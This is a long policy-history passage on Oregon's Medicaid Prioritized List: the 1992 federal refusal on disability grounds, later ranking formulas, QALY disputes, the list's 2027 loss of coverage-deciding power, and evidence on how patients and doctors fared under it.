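The refusal surprised most observers. According to Peters, critics had mainly attacked Oregon for asking some poor people to make sacrifices so that others could have coverage, and there had been almost no public debate about disability rights. Bodenheimer calls the grounds for the refusal "somewhat questionable". He reports that some Oregonians thought Bush, who was about to campaign against Bill Clinton, feared becoming known as the "rationing president". Sara Watson, in The American Prospect (1993), also thought disability rights might have been only a convenient reason, since Bush was accusing the Democrats of favouring rationing.

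The legal objection began before the summer of 1992. In December 1991 the National Legal Center for the Medically Dependent & Disabled, a pro-life litigation group, sent a memo to Christopher Smith, a Republican congressman, arguing that the plan violated disability law. Peters finds that HHS later adopted much of the memo's reasoning. Roggin reports that early in 1992 the Justice Department warned the federal Medicaid agency about a possible conflict with the ADA. Gail Wilensky, who had headed the agency, said it would have approved the plan if not for the legal opinion.

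None of this reveals Bush's motives, and Wilensky had served in his administration. His successor's actions are better evidence. Clinton had supported Oregon's plan as governor and as a presidential candidate, but in 1993 his officials still demanded further changes on disability grounds before approving it. Politics may explain why the Bush administration pressed the objection so hard. Michael Astrue, HHS's general counsel at the time, later wrote that Oregon had faced a new and stricter standard of review. But the objection continued after Bush left office, and the National Council on Disability still opposed Oregon's use of QALYs thirty years later in its *NCD Letter to Center for Medicaid and CHIP Services* (2022).

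Some specialists in medical ethics took the charge seriously. Paul Menzel argued in *Oregon's Denial: Disabilities and Quality of Life* (1992) that Oregon's use of quality of life to ration care had exposed it to charges of bias that "cannot be dismissed out of hand".

### The disability organisations

By one count, more than twenty disability rights groups objected to the plan. Watson reports that national organisations accused Oregon of treating some disabled people's lives as less valuable than others', and of explicitly denying care to groups such as the smallest premature babies. They wanted the government to reform the whole health system before it rationed anything. *Who gets to live?* quotes Bob Griss of the Center on Disability and Health, who wanted people to see access to care as "a Federal civil rights issue". Some critics claimed that any rationing would be unlawful discrimination.

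Watson sympathised with these groups but criticised them for offering no substantial way to control costs apart from simpler administration. Oregon's plan would also have given Medicaid to some disabled people who did not qualify for it, so blocking the plan denied them that coverage. In 1984, 2.1 million Americans of working age with a disability that limited their activities had no health insurance.

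Not all disabled people and their families opposed the plan. Governor Roberts, whose husband had paraplegia and whose son had autism, said that the Oregon chapter of the Arc, an organisation for people with intellectual disabilities, supported it and that disability groups in the state had helped with the ranking. Sullivan replied that it was misleading to suggest wide support, because disability organisations had sent him many objections and he had met with some of them. Both accounts may be accurate, since local groups could see who would gain coverage in Oregon, while national groups had to consider what other states might copy.

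Roberts also argued that the plan would not apply to disabled people until 1993. Sullivan answered that the delay protected only people who received Supplemental Security Income, a federal cash benefit. Other people with disabilities would have come under the list immediately.

### When the law forbids a public value

Quality of life and ability to function were near the top of the values from the community meetings. The participants had no obvious reason to be insincere, and many were probably thinking about their own futures. Someone can prefer to stay independent without believing that people who need help deserve less medical care. But when the Commission used these values to rank life-saving treatments, it turned that preference into something closer to that belief.

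The law could forbid a state to act on these values even if people held them sincerely, because one purpose of an anti-discrimination law is to protect a minority from the majority's assumptions. The ADA also has a democratic basis, since elected representatives passed it. Oregon therefore faced a conflict between what about a thousand residents had said at its meetings and what Congress had decided for the whole country.

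The Commission could have anticipated some of this, because section 504 already covered Medicaid when the meetings took place, a few months before Bush signed the ADA. The organisers could have told participants that federal law might limit how the state used their answers. They could also have asked separately about restoring function and about choosing whose life to save. Without that second question, neither the Commission nor HHS could know whether Oregonians wanted a person's expected disability to lower the priority of saving their life.

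## How did the ranking rule change after 1992, and why does it stop deciding coverage in 2027?

After HHS refused approval in August 1992, Oregon had to rank the treatments again without the telephone survey or the two values HHS had rejected. It also had to resolve the rankings of liver transplants and of treatment for the smallest premature babies. That September, Sullivan wrote in a letter to the New York Times that the HHS analysis was "a road map" for complying with the law. Terdal included the letter in his filing.

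### The repair of 1993

To make the new list, the Commission first used a computer to sort the treatments by how well they prevented death and by what they cost. According to the *2006 Biennial Review of the Prioritized List*, the commissioners then adjusted about three quarters of the lines by hand.

An earlier revision of the ranking rule had also given credit to treatments that made patients symptom-free. Many people with disabilities will have symptoms whatever treatment they receive, so this measure put them at a disadvantage. When HHS approved the plan in March 1993, it required Oregon to remove the measure.

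Ranking treatments by how well they prevent death corrects the fault that HHS was most justified in criticizing. The 1991 formula could rank a treatment that saves 60 patients in 100 above one that saves 95, because the 95 would need a walker or wheelchair. If only prevented deaths count, the survivors' disability doesn't affect the ranking.

But sorting this way is almost useless for much of medicine. On the 1991 list, 275 of the 709 pairs were in the four "very important" categories, which covered conditions that rarely or never kill. Treatments for these conditions prevent few deaths, so they would be ranked almost entirely by cost. If cheaper treatments went first, a hip replacement would fall below most of the others, however much pain it relieved. The commissioners would have to move it back up, which probably explains why they adjusted so many lines.

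### Was the survey's influence gone?

HHS had asked for evidence that forbidden factors had no effect on the list. Oregon complied in the sense that no number from the survey entered the new computer sort. The survey, or the values behind it, may still have affected the result. Bodenheimer reported that 85 per cent of the treatments ended up in almost the same position as before.

The lists may have stayed similar after the survey was removed because the commissioners remembered the old order and restored it, or because the survey had never mattered much. OTA's audit supports the second explanation. Net benefit, the only score that used the survey, hardly helped to predict a treatment's final rank once its category was known. Both explanations could be true, and the overall similarity of the lists is not enough to distinguish them. A better test would follow the few treatments that OTA found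 sensitive to the choice of raters, especially the six that crossed the funding line.

The Commission could also hardly rank non-fatal conditions sensibly without the values HHS had forbidden. A commissioner who puts hip replacement above treatment for warts is almost certainly thinking about pain and the ability to walk, even though HHS could stop the Commission from naming these as reasons.

The change also made the list harder to check, because Oregon dropped the biased survey number and relied more on commissioners' judgment. OTA had measured the survey's bias by ranking the treatments again with different answers. Nobody could test a commissioner's judgment that way, and auditors could not see the reasons behind it. For life-saving treatments, the change was probably still worth making, since the old formula gave a disabled survivor's life a lower value by design.

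### A formula for prevention

The next change began in the summer of 2005, when the commissioners were preparing a routine review and wondered whether the list put too little weight on keeping people healthy. They thought that more prevention and better care for chronic illness could also help sustain the programme as the population aged. They started work on a new method that December, and it took effect on 1 January 2008.

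The Commission sorted all 710 lines into nine new categories and gave each category a weight. The Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013) sets out the weights.

| Category | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Maternity and newborn care | 100 | Prenatal care |
| 2. Prevention and early detection | 95 | Immunisations |
| 3. Chronic disease management | 75 | Therapy for diabetes |
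| 4. Reproductive services | 70 | Contraception |
| 5. Comfort care | 65 | Hospice care |
| 6. Fatal conditions | 40 | Appendectomy |
| 7. Non-fatal conditions | 20 | Treatment of closed fractures |
| 8. Conditions that heal by themselves | 5 | Therapy for diaper rash |
| 9. Care with little or no effect | 1 | Therapy for viral warts |

Each line then received a score:

score = W × (H + S + P + V + T) × E × N

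- W is the category weight.
- H is the impact on healthy life, from 0 to 10.
- S is the impact on suffering, from 0 to 5, including the suffering of relatives.
- P is the effect on other people, from 0 to 5, such as the spread of an infection.
- V is the vulnerability of the people affected, from 0 to 5.
- T is tertiary prevention, from 0 to 5, meaning how far early treatment prevents complications other than death. It counts only in categories 6 and 7.
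- E is the effectiveness of the treatment, from 0 to 5.
- N is the need for medical services once a doctor has made the diagnosis, from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

If two lines have the same score, the one with the lower net cost goes first. Net cost is the cost of treating a typical case minus the cost of leaving it untreated, including any emergency care that would follow.

The Commission published two worked examples, treatment for schizophrenia and treatment for a mild sprain.

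| Factor | Schizophrenia | Mild sprain |
|---|---|---|
| Category weight (W) | 75 | 5 |
| Healthy life (H) | 8 | 1 |
| Suffering (S) | 4 | 1 |
| Effect on others (P) | 4 | 0 |
| Vulnerability (V) | 0 | 0 |
| Effectiveness (E) | 3 | 2 |
| Need for services (N) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Score | 75 × 16 × 3 × 1 = 3,600 | 5 × 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 2 |

Schizophrenia rose from line 159 to line 27. The sprain went from line 626 to line 628.

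In 1991, commissioners had to move treatment for hepatorenal syndrome down 440 lines by hand because it rarely worked. The new formula solves this problem by multiplying by effectiveness, so a treatment with an effectiveness of 0 scores 0, however severe the disease.

The weights also let the categories overlap. The highest possible score for a fatal condition is 40 × 30 × 5 × 1 = 6,000, so an excellent life-saving operation can rank above treatment for schizophrenia even though fatal conditions have a lower category weight. The highest possible score for a condition that heals by itself is 5 × 25 × 5 × 1 = 625. This keeps minor treatments well below schizophrenia however little they cost, so a low price can no longer raise a treatment's rank as it did for dental caps in 1990.

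The 2008 formula nearly ignores cost, which was half of the calculation in the 1990 draft. A $100,000 treatment can now rank above a $100 treatment because it scores one point more. The Commission had good reason to distrust its early cost data, but this is a strange way to rank treatments if the purpose is to get the most health from a fixed budget.

### Where the new numbers came from

The Commission's medical director and director worked with two physician members to rate more than 100 lines, which set the standard for each scale. The medical director then rated the rest with other physicians on the Commission and volunteers who had treated Medicaid patients. Physician members checked the ratings for consistency, and the public supplied none of them.

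The public's role was to support the general direction. A task force reviewed the values expressed in four sets of public forums since 1990 and in Oregon Health Decisions' regular surveys, and found support for more prevention. The Commission also sent a questionnaire to more than 200 physicians, hospitals, clinics and other health care groups, and 30 of the 31 replies favoured the change. Once the method had taken shape, the Commission held five focus groups, some with consumers and their advocates, and nobody objected to the direction.

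Thirty favourable replies from more than 200 invitations is thin evidence, though prevention had also ranked first among the thirteen values in 1990, which partly makes up for this. The consultation does not explain the weights, because people can want more prevention without agreeing that contraception should have a weight of 70 and appendectomy 40.

The Commission adjusted fewer than 5 per cent of the lines by hand, which makes the 2008 list much easier to reproduce than the earlier ones. This does not prove that the formula's order was right, because the commissioners had first decided what the new list should broadly look like, and they approved the category weights after a work group found that these produced an appropriate order in most cases. Much of the judgment had moved from the end of the process to the beginning. This was still an improvement, because anyone can now see a weight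 of 75 and dispute it.

The individual ratings remain open to question. The published example scores schizophrenia 0 for vulnerability without giving a reason, even though the definition of vulnerability mentions people with debilitating illnesses such as HIV disease or drug dependence. A score of 5 would have made the total 75 × 21 × 3 × 1 = 4,725.

The definition of the most important factor, H, also changed. In 2006, the Commission defined H as the harm a condition would do if untreated, allowing for the usual age at which it begins. By 2013, it defined H as the size of the benefit from treatment compared with no treatment. That benefit already depends on how well the treatment works, so multiplying H by effectiveness counts effectiveness twice.

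A condition with the maximum harm of 10 might have two treatments, one fully effective and one half as effective. If the other impact scores are zero, the first definition gives them scores of 10 × 5 = 50 and 10 × 2.5 = 25 before the category weight. The second definition gives them 10 × 5 = 50 and 5 × 2.5 = 12.5, so the weaker treatment falls from half the better one's score to a quarter. Schizophrenia kept its rating of 8 under both definitions, which suggests officials may have changed the description without rating the treatments again.

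### A funding line fixed between two diseases

In 2012 the legislature lost the power to save money by moving the funding line up the list. CMS's terms defined the funding line by the conditions on either side of it, so renumbering the list could not move it. Those terms appear in *Prioritized List Conversation Follow-Ups* (Sandoe, 2025), an email exchange that Sandoe began with CMS. The 2012 list had 692 entries, 498 of them funded, and the funding line fell between chronic sinusitis and keratoconjunctivitis, an inflammation of the eye. Willamette Week's *John Kitzhaber Is Still Fighting for His Oregon Health Plan* (2026) quotes the 2026 list, on which keratoconjunctivitis is still the first unfunded entry, at line 471.

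This took away most of the ranking's purpose. Oregon had ranked treatments so that it could cut the least important first when money ran short. If the state cannot cut from the bottom, a patient's coverage depends only on whether a treatment is above or below the cutoff, and it makes no difference whether the treatment is on line 27 or line 159.

### QALYs in 2024

Disability advocates continued to object to how Oregon ranked treatments. In February 2024, Terdal wrote to a House committee in support of Senate Bill 1508, which would ban the use of QALYs in ranking services on the list. He had worked on the issue as a volunteer advocate and as a contractor for the National Council on Disability, a federal agency that advises on disability policy. The bill became law that year.

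Terdal referred to "Oregon's use of QALY methods" as if it continued, but the documents he filed date from 1992. They are good evidence about the first list but provide little about the 2008 formula, which does not multiply years of life by a quality weight. The part of the formula closest to a QALY is H, which the Commission originally called the impact on "healthy life years". Officials assessing a new treatment may also encounter QALYs in published research, because economists commonly report a treatment's value as a cost per QALY. A ban could therefore affect the evidence officials use even if the formula did not have to change.

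In May 2024, HHS issued a rule under section 504 that bars programmes receiving federal money from using a measure that gives less value to extending life because of a disability, if this denies people care or gives them unequal access to it. The rule is narrower than a ban on QALYs because programmes may still count improvements in quality of life. It comes close to the limit that Peters drew for life-sustaining care in 1995.

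Oregon's 1991 formula would have had trouble complying with this rule because it lowered the score of a life-saving treatment if the survivors would use wheelchairs. Whether the 2008 formula complies depends on how physicians rate H. If they give 10 to a treatment that saves a life and restores full health, but 7 to one that saves a life with a disability, they are lowering the score for disability as the 1991 formula did. The published definition of H, "the magnitude of the benefit to the patient", does not specify whether they may do this.

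### Moving the list or ending it

The list's exemption from the rule on amount, duration and scope ends on 1 January 2027 under the waiver that CMS approved in 2022. From that day Oregon "must comply with all state plan rules", according to wording that the Oregon Health Authority (2026) quoted to legislators. A state plan is a state's description of its Medicaid programme under the ordinary federal rules. Those rules make some categories of care mandatory, and a state may not refuse a medically necessary treatment in a mandatory category solely because of its rank on a list.

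CMS's reasons are poorly documented. The Lund Report's *Oregon's landmark evidence-based coverage program is going away* (2024) quotes a state spokesperson saying CMS was concerned that the covered part of the list omitted mandatory services. When the reporters asked for documents, the state said CMS had raised the matter "informally through verbal negotiations". Advocates had also argued that using the list for children broke a federal guarantee of medically necessary care. Oregon gave way on that point, and since 2023 the list has not limited care for members under 21.

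State officials gave conflicting accounts of the list's future for adults. In 2022 Patrick Allen, then head of the Oregon Health Authority, said it would move to a different legal basis and "will continue to exist". After Sejal Hathi took over, the agency planned to eliminate it. According to The Lund Report's *Decades-old Oregon health care cost-control program will continue — for now* (2025), critics then found evidence that CMS had told the state only to remove the list from one federal agreement, and that the state could put it in another.

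In early 2025 the agency sought to dismantle the list through House Bill 2917, then asked the committee to drop the bill before its public hearing. A coalition of nearly 30 organisations, including the Oregon Medical Association and the Oregon chapter of the National Alliance on Mental Illness, supported keeping the list in a modified form. They called the list transparent, public and accountable. The coalition included several of the coordinated care organisations that manage most members' care under contract with the state.

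Bruce Goldberg, another former head of the agency, argued that the state would need the list to cope with federal cuts to Medicaid. But CMS had not let Oregon move the funding line up the list since 2012, so the state could not have used the list to absorb such cuts as its founders intended. It could still hold down spending by keeping new treatments of doubtful value below the line. Kitzhaber thought the state had underused the list and wanted to update it.

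Bridget Budbill of the Oregon Law Center, which provides legal aid, told legislators that the list had produced good results but required "significant trade offs for some individuals". Some people do not respond to the treatments above the line and have to seek an exception to get a different one. She said that many people never appeal when the plan denies them coverage. She expected the end of the list to bring "some modest reduction" in the complexity her clients faced.

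### How the work group split

The Oregon Health Authority set up a thirteen-member work group in August 2025 to plan the transition. The group's first recommendation was to keep the list in the state plan in 2027 "if possible", which was not what the agency had asked for. The agency's *Benefit Update Project Workgroup Recommendations* (2025) records each vote by name.

| Proposal | Yes | No | Abstained |
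|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the list in the state plan, if possible | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| If it must go, preserve HERC's role and independence | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Identify treatments that are "not medically necessary or appropriate" | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Write rules that allow individual medical review | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Let doctors send new evidence after a refusal, without delaying the patient's appeal | 11 | 0 | 0 |

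All six votes for keeping the list came from representatives of coordinated care organisations or a dental care organisation, which use it every day to approve or refuse care. Budbill and the representative of Disability Rights Oregon voted against. The members from HERC, the tribes and the behavioural health association abstained. The vote therefore shows strong support among these organisations but is weak evidence of what patients wanted.

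The six may still be right. They knew how the system worked, and a common list spares each organisation from inventing its own rules. The Coalition for Healthy Oregon, which represents coordinated care organisations, reports in *Work Group Mounts Effort to Save Oregon's Prioritized List* (2025) that the members who wanted to keep the list complained that officials had "failed to do basic due diligence" on the effects of the change.

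The two advocates also opposed a formal group of treatments labelled not medically necessary. The proposed group would have resembled the unfunded part of the list, but without its comorbidity rule, which lets a patient get treatment below the line if it would help a covered condition. For instance, the plan does not normally pay for allergy shots for hay fever, but it does if the patient has asthma that the shots would improve. The advocates and the care organisations agreed on individual review and new evidence.

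### CMS's answers in January 2026

In December 2025, Emma Sandoe, Oregon's Medicaid director, asked CMS in writing what the state could keep. The answers, which arrived in January, dealt with each use of the list separately:

- Oregon could not transfer the list to its state plan. It had to describe each service under its federal benefit category, with any limits.
- It could "continue to use the prioritized list to guide medical necessity criteria", though these criteria belonged in manuals for doctors and patients.
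- HERC could go on reviewing evidence and writing the criteria if the state wished.
- The state and the care organisations could not base coverage on a treatment's position relative to the funding line.
- Oregon could decide for itself whether a treatment with little evidence was medically necessary, as long as patients could appeal.

The critics in the earlier dispute were right that CMS had not required Oregon to abolish the list, and the state agency's original plan went further than necessary. But Allen's assurance that the list would continue was misleading, because the part of it that made Oregon unique could not continue after the move.

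### The bill that died

House Bill 4003, which the legislature took up in February 2026, was the agency's second attempt to change state law. *HB 4003 -1 Staff Measure Summary* (Kihn-Stang, 2026) describes a version that would have replaced the list in state law with "clinical coverage policies" from HERC. A narrower amendment kept the list's name. The agency's leaders told the House health committee that this version would simply remove the ranking and the funding line (Hathi and Sandoe, 2026, *The Prioritized List of Health Services and the Benefit Update Project (BUP)*).

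They argued that a mismatch between state and federal law could cost Oregon federal money. It could also cause confusion at appeal hearings, because a patient, a care organisation and a judge might disagree about which law defined the benefits.

The Coalition for a Healthy Oregon, which represented seven care organisations with more than 450,000 members, replied that the statute on the funding line would stop applying to Medicaid when the waiver expired, whether or not the bill passed. Both sides accepted that rank could no longer justify a refusal, but they disagreed about whether to update the statute first. The agency's concern about hearings was reasonable, since an outdated statute could lead to disputes, but the opponents could fairly say that the agency already had the power to comply.

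The coalition went further in *Questions and Comments on HB 4003* (2026), predicting that the bill would "inevitably" cause some of the most vulnerable people, including children, to lose access to the Oregon Health Plan. The bill did not tighten eligibility, and the list had already stopped limiting children's care. The prediction could therefore come true only indirectly, for example if higher costs led the state to cut enrolment.

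On 12 February the bill's sponsor, Representative Rob Nosse, declared it dead. Willamette Week's *Bill to Alter Oregon Health Plan "Is Dead," Sponsor Says* (2026) reports that he said the bill failed because committee members had responded to lobbying by Kitzhaber and the care organisations. Nosse said the legislature would consider any necessary statutory changes in 2027. The day before, Hathi had told the committee that without the bill her agency would make the changes administratively and preserve as much of the list as federal law allowed.

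### What replaces the funding line

From 1 January 2027, coverage is to depend on whether the treatment belongs to a category of care that Oregon's state plan covers and whether it is medically necessary for the patient. HERC will still publish lists of conditions and treatments, with guidelines on when each treatment is appropriate. Wilson gives the example of weight-loss surgery, which the present guideline places on line 317 for patients who meet certain criteria. The new guideline will use the same criteria to define when the surgery is medically necessary.

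HERC reviewed the unfunded part of the list in 2025 to decide which treatments met the state's definition of medical necessity. Those that did will gain coverage if they are within the state plan. Hathi and Sandoe's examples include treatment for allergic rhinitis, physical therapy for chronic pelvic pain and surgery for foot ulcers in people with diabetes. The Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Health Plan (OHP) Benefit Update Project* also lists treatment for tension headaches and fibromyalgia. Cosmetic treatment will remain uncovered, as will infertility treatment, which Oregon excludes from its benefits.

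The state promises that nobody will lose a service the plan covers today, and it estimates that the new services will raise its payments to the care organisations by 0.7 per cent. If that estimate is right, the funding line was saving little money by the end compared with the coverage that will replace it. Terdal had expected this in 2024, when he told The Lund Report that the state was "just bending to reality".

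The reasons for refusals may change more than the coverage does. According to Sandoe, other states' Medicaid programmes would consider many of the treatments below Oregon's line medically unnecessary. She says a smaller number, such as acupuncture for tension headaches and some eyelid surgery, may be necessary but go unfunded because the budget does not cover them. The old rule allowed Oregon to refuse such a treatment without denying that the patient needed it. Under the new rule, a care organisation that refuses a treatment as medically unnecessary has to defend that medical judgment, which the patient can dispute with evidence from a doctor.

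This is a real gain for patients, but the state still has a limited budget, and the rules no longer make clear how to handle a treatment that works but is very expensive. Oregon can openly limit the amount of a service or leave out optional benefits. It might also be tempted to tighten the definition of medical necessity, and patients would then be told that a treatment was medically unnecessary when the state had refused it because of its cost.

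Oregon planned to submit the necessary changes to its state plan by 1 October 2026. CMS has 90 days to review them, so an answer could come as late as 30 December, two days before the funding line stops deciding coverage.

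## What happened once the list governed coverage?

The list took effect in February 1994 as one part of the Oregon Health Plan, the state's reformed Medicaid programme. At the same time, Oregon opened Medicaid to everyone below the federal poverty level and began requiring most members to join managed care plans. In January 1995, the state extended the plan to elderly and disabled people and children in foster care. Comparing Oregon before and after 1994 therefore measures the combined effect of these changes, and isolating the list's effect requires other evidence.

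Much of that evidence comes from Health Economics Research, a firm the federal Medicaid agency hired to evaluate the plan. Its researchers surveyed members and doctors and analysed enrolment and claims records. CMS's *Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Reform Demonstration* summarises their findings for 1994 to 1999.

### Who gained coverage

The plan added more than 100,000 people to Medicaid in its first three years, according to Bodenheimer. The state had expected the newly eligible group to grow slowly, from an average of 78,300 people in the second year to 117,600 in the fifth. Instead, the group passed 134,000 in the second year and fell to about 81,000 by the end of the fifth, as Haber, Khatutsky and Mitchell (2000) report in *Covering Uninsured Adults Through Medicaid*.

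Nearly 428,000 people had coverage through the expansion at some point in those five years, most of them for less than a year. The plan had no waiting period for existing illnesses, so people could join when they fell ill and leave when they recovered. Its childless adults were much sicker than people with commercial insurance, whom the state had expected them to resemble. In a 1998 survey of 903 expansion members, 36.5 per cent of childless adults said a disability prevented them from working, compared with 11.1 per cent of adults with children.

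Estimates of how much the plan reduced the number of uninsured people differ widely. *Retracing the Oregon trail* (Ham, 1998) reports that the uninsured share of the population fell from 18 per cent in 1993 to 11 per cent in 1996, and attributes the fall to both the plan and economic growth. The Census Bureau found a smaller fall, from 14 per cent in 1991 to 12 per cent in 1995.

Oregon's 100,000 new members were about 3 per cent of its 3.2 million residents. Even if all of them had been uninsured before, the expansion could explain less than half of a seven-point fall. The Census figures fit the enrolment figures better. The national uninsured rate rose from 14 to 15 per cent over the same years, so by 1995 Oregon was three points below where the national trend would have put it, or about 96,000 people. Rounding makes the match look closer than it is, but three points is a more believable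 estimate than seven. The plan also left out many poor people, and in 1998, 23 per cent of Oregonians below the poverty level still had no insurance.

By 2000, ten other states and the District of Columbia had extended public coverage to adults outside the traditional Medicaid groups without using a ranked list. Tennessee alone had added 400,000 people. The list may have helped persuade Oregon's voters and legislators to support the state's expansion, but that is hard to test.

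Under the 1989 bargain, people already on Medicaid risked losing services so that others could join. CMS concludes that Oregon covered the new members "without compromising care for existing Medicaid eligibles". Its evidence is that new and traditional members received similar care. But the same list applied to both groups, so the comparison does not show whether traditional members had received more care before 1994.

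The benefit package is better evidence that members gained overall. It now covered dental care and organ transplants for all members, after the state had cut both before the reform. The list was partly responsible, because the Commission had ranked many transplants and preventive services high enough for the legislature to fund them.

### Who paid for it

State administrators estimated that in its first five years the list saved 2 per cent of what Oregon would have spent under its old system. This seems to conflict with Bodenheimer's account, in which the state calculated that treatments below the line made up about 10 per cent of medical spending, and cut its fixed payments to managed care plans by 10 per cent.

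The two figures probably use different baselines. The 10 per cent is the saving from leaving some lines unfunded, compared with a package that covers everything. The 2 per cent is the net saving compared with the old package. It is smaller because Oregon also started paying for some services that the old package had left out.

Evidence on the whole plan's cost is mixed. By Bodenheimer's figures, Oregon spent 36 per cent more on Medicaid in 1996 than in 1993 and covered 39 per cent more people, so spending per member fell by about 2 per cent. By the same calculation, spending per member rose by 17 per cent nationally. Yet CMS reports that cost per member grew faster in Oregon than nationally after the plan began. The CMS finding deserves more weight because the federal evaluators were independent of the state and followed the plan for longer. Bodenheimer took his Oregon spending figure from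 a presentation by state Medicaid officials, and it stops in 1996.

Most of the money for the expansion came from managed care and new taxes. By December 1996, 82 per cent of members belonged to managed care plans. Voters overwhelmingly approved a 30-cent cigarette tax to support the programme. In January 2018 they approved further taxes to fund Medicaid for up to 350,000 people. The Milbank Memorial Fund, a health policy foundation, called this "a rousing show of social solidarity" but also financially fragile.

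Later claims of much larger savings are about a different reform. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, credits Oregon with saving $2.2 billion through the coordinated care organisations it introduced in 2012. There is independent evidence that they reduced costs. Oregon's spending on five types of service fell by 7 per cent relative to neighbouring Washington's after the change, mainly because patients used less hospital care. The list was in force before and after 2012, so it cannot explain the difference.

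Supporters also credit the list with high rates of insurance. *Oregon's Prioritized List*, a timeline that legislators received in 2025, states that the list "has allowed 97% of Oregonians to have health coverage". The chief executive of a care organisation makes a similar claim on the website of the Coalition for a Healthy Oregon. The same timeline records a more likely cause, Oregon's expansion of Medicaid under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 federal health reform. The federal government paid at least 90 per cent of the cost of covering people who joined through the expansion, and offered the same terms to states without a list.

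### Patients who met with a refusal

Health Economics Research's *Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Reform Demonstration* (1998) includes a 1996 survey of more than 1,400 members. Interviewers asked whether the plan had ever refused to pay for a test or treatment that the member thought necessary, and 32 per cent said yes. The most common reason was that the treatment was below the line, which had happened to about 12 per cent of all members. In many other cases, the member had broken a managed care rule, such as by going to an emergency room without approval.

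Commonly refused treatments included hernia repair, chiropractic treatment, dental splints, nicotine patches and circumcision of newborns. Half of the people who were refused a service for any reason got it anyway. Patients usually paid for treatments below the line themselves, while emergency room bills often went unpaid. In 8 per cent of cases the plan eventually paid, presumably after an appeal. Among people who went without, 60 per cent said their health had worsened, and such reports were more common when the treatment was below the line.

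CMS's summary of the whole evaluation gives somewhat different figures for adults, which allow a rough estimate of how many people the list may have harmed.

| Step | Share of the previous group | Share of all adult members |
|---|---|---|
| The plan refused to pay for something | 25% | 25% |
| The treatment was below the line | 42% | 10.5% |
| The patient went without it | About two thirds | 7% |
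| The patient reported worse health as a result | Two thirds | 4.7% |

About one adult in twenty blamed the list for a decline in health. Their reports do not prove that the missing treatment caused the decline, because a bad back or a hernia can get worse anyway. The researchers compared people who got the service despite the refusal with people who went without it, and found no evidence that the service affected health.

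That result is reassuring, but the evidence for it is not very strong. Twelve per cent of 1,400 is about 170 people, and dividing them by whether they got the treatment leaves two small groups. The groups may also have differed from the start, since someone in severe pain has more reason to find the money. The evaluators had similar trouble with low back pain, which was below the line. Patients who had it did worse than patients with funded conditions, but the evaluators could not tell whether the list or the nature of back pain was the cause.

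Other complaints had more to do with managed care than with the list. Members were more likely than privately insured people to report going without needed prescription drugs. They most often said that their plan or primary care doctor had refused the drugs. Yet they were more satisfied overall with their care and coverage than other low-income people, insured or not.

### Doctors who gave the treatment anyway

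Doctors sometimes treated conditions that the plan did not cover. In 1998 the evaluators mailed a survey to 1,329 doctors, and *Physician Participation in the Oregon Health Plan* (Kulas and Khatutsky, 2001) analysed 794 replies. The survey included a question about how often doctors denied treatment after diagnosing a condition that was not covered.

| Doctors | Never | Rarely | Sometimes | Usually | Always |
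|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 41% | 26% | 21% | 9% | 2% |
| Specialists | 53% | 16% | 18% | 8% | 2% |

Only about one doctor in ten usually or always did what the list implied, and about half never billed patients for uncovered treatment. One doctor wrote, "I have come to ignore the list." Others may have ignored it without knowing, since 74 per cent of primary care doctors and 62 per cent of specialists found it difficult to tell what the plan did not cover.

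Doctors may have exaggerated their generosity, and the survey did not show what kind of treatment they gave. A doctor can easily give advice or a simple remedy, but hernia surgery needs an operating room and someone to pay for it. This would explain how so many doctors could say they never denied treatment while one in ten members reported being refused it because of the line.

The plan's own rules also allowed patients to get treatment for low-ranked conditions in several ways. Medicaid paid for the diagnostic visit, so a patient with acute bronchitis could get treatment at that visit even though the condition was unfunded. Some patients qualified through another line on the list. Treatment for pulmonary sarcoidosis, a lung disease, was near the bottom of the 1995 list, but patients could receive steroids under line 158, which covered respiratory failure.

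The largest gap was in managed care. The state enforced the list directly only for the 13 per cent of members whose doctors it paid for each service. For the other 87 per cent, it paid health plans less and let them decide whether to provide unfunded care at their own expense. One plan, CareOregon, approved a $75,000 course of chemotherapy and a bone marrow transplant for a nine-year-old with a brain tumour, although the treatment was unproven and below the line. Ten years after Oregon stopped paying for transplants, a child's need could still override the rule meant to settle such cases, but a committee inside a health plan now made the decision.

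Some doctors recorded a covered diagnosis for a patient whose real illness was below the line, as OTA had predicted in 1992. Bodenheimer writes that they did so "occasionally". Nobody seems to have counted these cases, and the 1998 survey asked about treating and billing patients but not about changing the diagnosis. OTA had in mind doctors who billed for each service. These doctors treated only a small share of members after 1994, which may have limited the practice.

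Recoding and unreported treatment also distort the data the state needs to run the list. A quarter of doctors never reported uncovered treatment to the patient's plan, and Kulas and Khatutsky estimate that plans recorded perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of it. An actuary who priced the unfunded lines from those records would underestimate their cost. False diagnoses make funded conditions look more common than they are.

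### Moving the line

The legislature moved the line up the list only a few times in the 1990s, and each move needed federal approval.

| Date | Last funded line | Lines on the list | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 581 | 745 | The legislature moves the line from 606 |
| 1997 | 578 | 745 | The state asks for 574, and the federal agency allows 578 |
| May 1998 | 574 | 743 | The agency approves a revised list after a long delay |
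| 2002 | 566 | | |
| October 2007 | 530 | 710 | |
| 2012 | 498 | 692 | CMS bars moves that reduce benefits |
| 2026 | 470 | 641 | |

The 2002 figure comes from the Independence Institute, a think tank that opposes the list, and the 2007 figure comes from the Commission's notice. The Commission merged and reordered lines over the years, so the later numbers do not mean that Oregon kept cutting.

The 1997 request shows how little money a small move of the line could save. Moving the line from 581 to 578 removed coverage for anal fistula surgery, treatment for a weak anal sphincter and repairs to broken dental appliances. The state also wanted to drop four more lines, which included repair of badly torn knee ligaments and treatment for most warts. According to CMS, the state raised the line twice to relieve its budget and each time saved "only a fraction" of what it needed.

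If a ranking is good, the treatments at the bottom do little and few people need them, so dropping them is likely to save little. Larger savings require cutting treatments that matter, and patients, doctors and federal officials object to those cuts. The evaluators thought the coverage line was unlikely to move further because they expected the next cuts to reach essential services and the federal agency to refuse them.

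### Cutting people instead

Senate Bill 27 had barred the state from covering a budget shortfall by removing people from Medicaid, but Oregon began restricting eligibility less than two years after the plan started. From October 1995, it judged applicants by their average income over three months instead of their income in the previous month. It also turned away people with assets above $5,000 and, until 1999, full-time college students.

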